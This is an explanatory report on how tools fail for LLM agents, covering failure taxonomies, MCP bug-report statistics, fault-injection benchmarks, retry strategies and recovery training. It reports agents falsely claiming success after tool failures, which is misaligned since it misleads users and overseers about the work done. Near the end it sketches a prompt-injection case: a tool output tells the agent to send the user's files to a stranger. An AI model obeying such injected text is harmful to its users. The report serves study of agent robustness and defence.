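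A signaled failure can be inconsistent across callers. Suppose the river tool's database breaks, and one server returns an error while another serves yesterday's level from a cache with no warning. The failure is signaled to callers who get the error but not to those who get the old level, so neither label fits the failure as a whole. It is better to record the domain and the signal for each caller, then compare callers to determine consistency. An advantage of the mixed case is that an agent that gets the error can warn the others if they share their results.

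### Eight failure symptoms

In their earlier report, Avižienis and colleagues listed eight "failure symptoms" that name combinations of the axes: false alarm, degraded service, safe shutdown, signaled failure, crash failure, unsignaled failure, deceptive failure and Byzantine failure. These symptoms don't match the eight classes one to one. For instance, all four inconsistent classes would be Byzantine, and a deceptive failure (presumably a wrong value that looks right) is also unsignaled.

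The earlier report divided failures into controlled and uncontrolled, while the 2004 paper divides them into signaled and unsignaled. The two divisions differ for a tool that detects a broken sensor and shuts down without reporting the fault. Its failure is arguably controlled, because the designer chose that behavior, but it is unsignaled. The 2004 paper discusses false alarms, degraded modes and safe shutdown under detectability. Its division is easier to apply to other people's tools, because an agent's developer can see whether a response contains a warning but usually can't see what the tool's designer intended.

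### What people report about MCP servers

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, counted how often people report different kinds of tool failure. They needed the counts for MCP-Injector, their software for injecting faults into tool calls. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers and up to 200 recent issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed code changes) from each. After filtering, 57,240 discussion threads remained, and GPT-4o sorted them by failure mode and persistence. Two researchers independently labeled 117 of the threads, and agreement was high (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93 for failure mode and 0.80 for persistence).

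Most threads (42,411) did not describe a failure, and 261 were unclear. The other 14,568 can be grouped by domain and signal:

| Group | Failure modes (threads) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, signaled | explicit error (10,393) | 10,393 | 71.3% |
| Content, unsignaled | incorrect output (1,939), invalid output (584), minor mistake (202) | 2,725 | 18.7% |
| Timing, unsignaled | silent drop (1,217), delayed response (233) | 1,450 | 10.0% |

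An invalid output breaks the tool's schema or has the wrong data type, so a client that checks the schema can detect it without a warning. Some of the delays may have come with a notice, but the categories don't record that.

The table counts error messages as content, as Iannillo and colleagues do, so 90% of the reported failures are content failures. If error messages are counted separately, the share falls to 19%. Iannillo and colleagues also define a failure by what the client expects. An error message that correctly rejects a mistaken request may therefore count as a failure here, although it would be correct service under the 2004 definitions.

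These figures show how often people report each kind of failure, not how often it happens. Before a failure can appear on GitHub, somebody has to notice it, attribute it to the server and write it up. An error message helps with all of this, and its text can be pasted into the report. Few people will report a plausible wrong number, because few will know it is wrong. Suppose people are ten times less likely to report an unsignaled failure than a signaled one. The 4,175 unsignaled failures, which make up 29% of the failures in the table, would then represent about 80% of all failures.

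A thread also usually covers a fault, not each failure the fault causes. A bug that has misled a thousand agents may therefore have only one thread, just like a bug that affected only the person who reported it.

Trackers also overrepresent repeatable failures, since maintainers normally ask how to reproduce a problem. Of the 13,824 failures whose persistence GPT-4o could determine, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent and 0.75% were transient, meaning they soon went away without intervention. By contrast, Avižienis and colleagues had earlier reported that most design faults remaining in large, complex software are "elusive", or hard to reproduce. Iannillo and colleagues compare their figure with a study of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, in which a much smaller majority, 61.4%, were repeatable. They acknowledge the bias and call their mix of faults a stress profile.

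Timing failures were intermittent more often than content failures were (16% versus 7%). This is plausible because delays often depend on how busy a server is.

The classification recorded what went wrong and whether it recurred, but not consistency, meaning whether other users of the same server saw the same thing. The GitHub counts can therefore fill in the domain and signal columns of the eight-class table but can't be divided further by consistency.

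### Agents under the reported mix of failures

Iannillo and colleagues then injected faults in these proportions into the tool calls of working agents. They ran OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B in each of three agent frameworks on 25 tasks, with three repetitions. A language model graded each run. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The score still fell by 57% among tasks that agents completed both with and without faults, so most of the drop came from worse answers rather than unfinished runs.

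The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest difference. Both models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

The drop is severe partly because MCP-Injector drew a fault at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to any tool. In most runs, therefore, an agent that switched tools met the same kind of fault again. The score of 3.23 mostly reflects how well an agent performs when all of its tools are broken, which is a much harsher test than losing one server. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults were transient or intermittent, so the experiment hardly covers temporary failures. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with injection switched on, and excluding those runs increases the drop from 60% to 67%.

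The grader also rewarded some doubtful behavior. One agent computed unit conversions from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.3 for task completion. Another told the user that it couldn't reach the map search it needed, offered to try a different approach, and scored zero on every measure. Reporting the problem may have been the best it could do, but a task-completion score doesn't count that.

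After a failed call, agents called a different tool in 57% of cases, called the same one again in 21% and stopped using tools in 22%. The framework seems to have strongly influenced this choice. Agents switched tools after 68% of failures with a framework that makes a new plan in every round, compared with 33% with the other two frameworks.

Unsignaled failures also kept agents working longer. Runs with permanently incorrect outputs had 7.5 faulty calls on average, compared with 4.2 in runs with permanent error messages, probably because the agents had no obvious reason to stop.

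### Which classes benchmarks inject

Other benchmarks, including ToolMaze by Zhu and colleagues, inject some of the same failures. When several equivalent tools are available in ToolMaze, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, and the others keep working. The agent can't avoid the fault by luck, but it can recover by switching tools, which was usually impossible in the MCP-Injector experiment.

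According to Iannillo and colleagues, ReliabilityBench (Gupta, 2026) covers timeouts, rate limits and schema drift, in which a tool's inputs or outputs change format. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses six kinds of failure with an explicit signal and three without. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues) presents FAIL-TaLMs, which has 1,749 examples that test missing tools and vague requests. These examples only partly fit the taxonomy, because a vague request isn't a tool failure.

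Timing failures are simulated less realistically. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) simulates a timeout by having the first tool call return the text "Tool execution timed out". The model might well see that text after a real timeout, so this is a fair test of how it interprets the message. But the response isn't delayed, so the agent's software doesn't have to determine how long to wait. MCP-Injector does make agents wait, either by holding a response for 30 seconds or by never responding.

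| Failure | Benchmarks that inject it |
|---|---|
| Error message in place of a result | MCP-Injector, ToolMaze, ReliabilityBench, Bench2Robust |
| Wrong or incomplete content without a message | MCP-Injector, ToolMaze, Bench2Robust, AgentCheck, RITE, RetryRealistic |
| Timeout presented as a message | *AgentRobustBench*, Bench2Robust |
| Real delay or silence | MCP-Injector |
| Different results for different callers | none of these |

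None of these benchmarks gives several observers different versions of the same answer. ToolMaze gives every model the same faulty response on a given task, which is sensible for comparing models but makes every failure consistent. MCP-Injector's intermittent faults vary over time for a single agent, so they concern persistence rather than consistency between observers. The closest work that Iannillo and colleagues cite is a proposal by Owotogbe (2025) to disrupt communication between agents, but it targets messages rather than tools.

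The missing test would not be hard to build. A researcher could place an injector in front of each of two subagents and compare runs in which both receive a stale price with runs in which only one does. The researcher would measure how often the coordinating agent notices the conflict, and whether it notices more often when the subagents pass on the prices rather than just their conclusions.

### Retry or switch

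A failure's persistence, which isn't one of the three axes, often matters more to an agent than its class, because a retry can fix a temporary problem but only wastes time on a permanent one. In ToolMaze, agents recovered from error messages about twice as often when the fault occurred once as when it was permanent.

An agent usually can't tell from one failure whether the fault will persist, but it can learn from retries. Let π be the probability that the fault is permanent, and r the probability that a temporary fault is still there at the next attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the fault is permanent after k failed retries is

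P(permanent) = π / [π + (1 − π)rᵏ].

With r = 20%, this gives:

| Estimate before any retry | After 1 failed retry | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 74% | 93% |
| 50% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 91% | 98% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Two or three failed retries are therefore strong evidence of a permanent fault unless permanent faults are very rare. The last row uses the share of permanent failures on GitHub, which is probably too high for everyday use. Retries in quick succession aren't independent, since a server that was overloaded a second ago is likely still overloaded. An agent learns more if it uses exponential backoff, which means waiting longer before each attempt, such as one second, then two, then four. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends this because it also avoids adding load to a struggling service.

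Iannillo and colleagues examined the written reasoning of the larger model in one framework and found no case in which it worked out whether a fault was permanent. The model tended to guess that its arguments were in the wrong format and to try a small variation. In one run, the agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

### What to do about each class

The best response depends mainly on what the agent receives, and a tool's designer can often make that response easier.

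| What the agent receives | What the agent should do | What the designer can provide |
|---|---|---|
| An error message or warning | Wait, correct the request or switch, depending on the cause, and tell the user if nothing works | The cause, whether the call is safe to repeat, and when to try again |
| Notice of a delay | Wait if the deadline allows, or switch | An expected time and a way to collect the result later |
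| Nothing | Stop waiting at a deadline, check whether any action took effect, then retry or switch | A time limit inside the tool that ends in an error message, and idempotency keys |
| A plausible wrong answer | Compare it with another source before an important step | Dates, version numbers, counts of missing items and checks on the output |
| An answer that conflicts with another caller's | Keep the newer version if both have version numbers, or else find another source and report the conflict | Version numbers and a documented limit on how far copies may lag |

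An agent that receives a plausible wrong answer has no reason to suspect it, so it needs a rule for when to compare answers with another source, such as checking every price above $500. Another caller's answer from the same tool can expose only an inconsistent failure, because a consistent one gives every caller the same wrong answer. Since the agent can't know beforehand which kind it faces, an independent tool is the safer choice.

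Dionysius Lardner gave this advice in 1834, in a passage that Avižienis and colleagues quote in their earlier report. He wrote that the surest check on a calculation is to have separate and independent human computers perform it, preferably by different methods. Avižienis and colleagues add that identical copies of a system can tolerate elusive design faults, because a second attempt may not trigger them, but that tolerating repeatable design faults requires separate designs. Two weather tools that buy their data from the same provider are not independent in this sense, even if different companies run them.

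Switching requires an alternative, and AWS advises developers to prepare one in advance, such as a second tool, a reduced mode of operation or a handover to a person. It also recommends automatic cutoffs that stop calls to a failing tool, so that one broken service doesn't bring down the agents that depend on it.

Agents may recover well once they know what is wrong with a tool. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools and then gave them a short hint about the problem. The hint turned most failures into successes, so most of the failed tasks were solvable and the agents had failed to diagnose the problem.

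### Tools that fail in chosen ways

A designer can also restrict which classes of failure occur. The 2004 paper calls the result a fail-controlled system and names several types. In a fail-stop (or fail-halt) system, nearly all failures are halts. If the output gets stuck at one value, the system is fail-passive, and if it disappears, the system is fail-silent. (The earlier report treated "fail-halt" and "fail-silent" as synonyms.) A fail-safe system is defined by the consequences of its failures, nearly all of which do only minor harm.

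If its sensor breaks, a fail-passive river tool keeps returning the last level it measured. The agent can't distinguish that old level from a current one, so a stuck output is a poor choice for an agent's tool, though it may be a good one for a machine, such as a valve that stays in its last position. A fail-silent tool returns nothing, so the agent at least doesn't get a wrong number. An error message is better still, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a deadline and then guess whether the tool is broken or slow.

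All of these definitions apply "to an acceptable extent", because a designer can't guarantee that the tool will detect every error. The tool will often have some doubt about a value without knowing that it is wrong. Suppose the value is wrong with probability p, a wrong value costs the caller W, and an error message costs E in delay and extra work. Returning the value costs pW on average, so the tool should withhold it if

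p > E / W.

If a wrong value costs $40 and an error message costs $2, the tool should withhold any value with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. But a tool's designer seldom knows these costs, and they differ between callers. Someone curious about the river would accept far more doubt than someone deciding whether to evacuate a campsite. So it is often better to return the value with a warning and let the caller decide.

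Some tools can't reliably detect their own failures. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites evidence that an explicit error flag stops agents from making up results when an API fails, but points out that a search tool can't set such a flag reliably. If the answer isn't in its index, the tool can still return a full list of the closest passages. It would have to use clues such as how well those passages match the query to predict that the answer is missing. A search tool can therefore be fail-silent when its server breaks but not when its index lacks the answer.

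### Training agents to recover

Two groups trained models to handle tool failures. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) injected failures into recorded tool-use conversations. GPT-5 then wrote recovery steps, such as a retry, a corrected request, a different tool or an orderly stop. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on more than 50,000 of these conversations. They also gave the trained agents more than 55 example failures with recommended responses. When a call fails, the agent looks up the most similar example and uses the response recommended for it.

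| Model | Recovery rate, untrained | With PALADIN | With PALADIN but no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 89.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 94.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 79.8% | 48.6% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 96.1% | 81.2% |

Both the training and the examples seem to help. With Gemma, the agent also falsely claimed success less often, after 71% of failures before training and 17% with PALADIN. Training Gemma only on successful conversations helped much less, raising its recovery rate to 33%.

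The size of the gains is harder to trust. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recovery steps for training and graded the results using guidelines that specified the expected recovery, so a high score may partly mean that a model has learned to respond as GPT-5 would. The paper also gives two task-success rates for Gemma, 78.4% and 87.4%.

Vuddanti and colleagues say their injected failures follow ToolScan, an existing list of seven error types. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes these as mistakes by the agent, such as wrong argument names or invented functions. The timeouts and broken outputs that PALADIN is supposed to address are failures of the tool. PALADIN's lookup also starts when the agent detects an error during execution, so it offers little protection against a wrong value that looks plausible.

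Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen models in scenarios where the agent has to retry, switch to an equivalent tool or recognize that no route remains. They combined reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks despite failures, with a memory that supplies the model's context with recovery rules, possible replacement tools and estimates of how likely each tool is to recover. On retail customer-service tasks that the models hadn't trained on, the memory alone raised success by 16.8 points, reinforcement learning alone by 6.3, and the two together by 20.7 (from 35.3% to 56.0%).

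The effects varied with the type of failure:

| Failure | Success, base model | With memory | With memory and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Rate limit | 15.2% | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Malformed response | 11.5% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| Login error | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% |
| Schema drift | 14.9% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| Partial result | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
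| Stale result | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Wrong fact | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The memory added 19 points on average for the six failures with an explicit signal but only 2 points for the three without one. This makes sense, because an agent can't look up the right response to a failure it hasn't noticed. Training added about 7 points in both groups. This result is more interesting, because prompts and retries had done little for unsignaled failures in other experiments. But it could partly be chance, since each model was trained only once.

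The base model did better with unsignaled failures than with signaled ones, the reverse of the pattern in RITE. This is probably because an error blocks a step the task requires, whereas the agent can often finish a customer's request even when one result contains a wrong value.

Much of the memory's benefit came from its fixed rules and list of replacement tools. On a larger set of tasks that included the training tasks, these alone raised success from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the learned estimates alone raised it only to 24.9%. A developer could write such rules without training a model. The study supports training for retrying and switching but not for giving up, because the agents received no reward when they correctly stopped.

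### Side effects and hostile content

The axes describe what a tool returns, so they leave out what it did, such as whether a payment went through before the call timed out. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) lets an agent retry after it picks the wrong tool, unless the first call could do irreversible damage, such as leaking a password. A developer who records failures should therefore note separately whether the call could change anything and whether it did.

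The axes also don't distinguish accidents from attacks. The river tool might return the correct level followed by a sentence telling the agent to send its user's files to a stranger. This would be an unsignaled content failure, the same class as returning yesterday's level without a date. But an attacker can choose text that passes the agent's checks and send it only to agents that seem worth attacking. A second call doesn't make the first response safe, because the instruction is already in the agent's context window. Avižienis and colleagues include malice in their classification of faults, which are the causes of failures, and Iannillo and colleagues exclude attacks from their experiment.

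A malicious tool may return only correct outputs. For example, it could report the correct river level on time to every caller while secretly selling their locations. This violates the callers' confidentiality, but the agent could not detect it from anything the tool returns.
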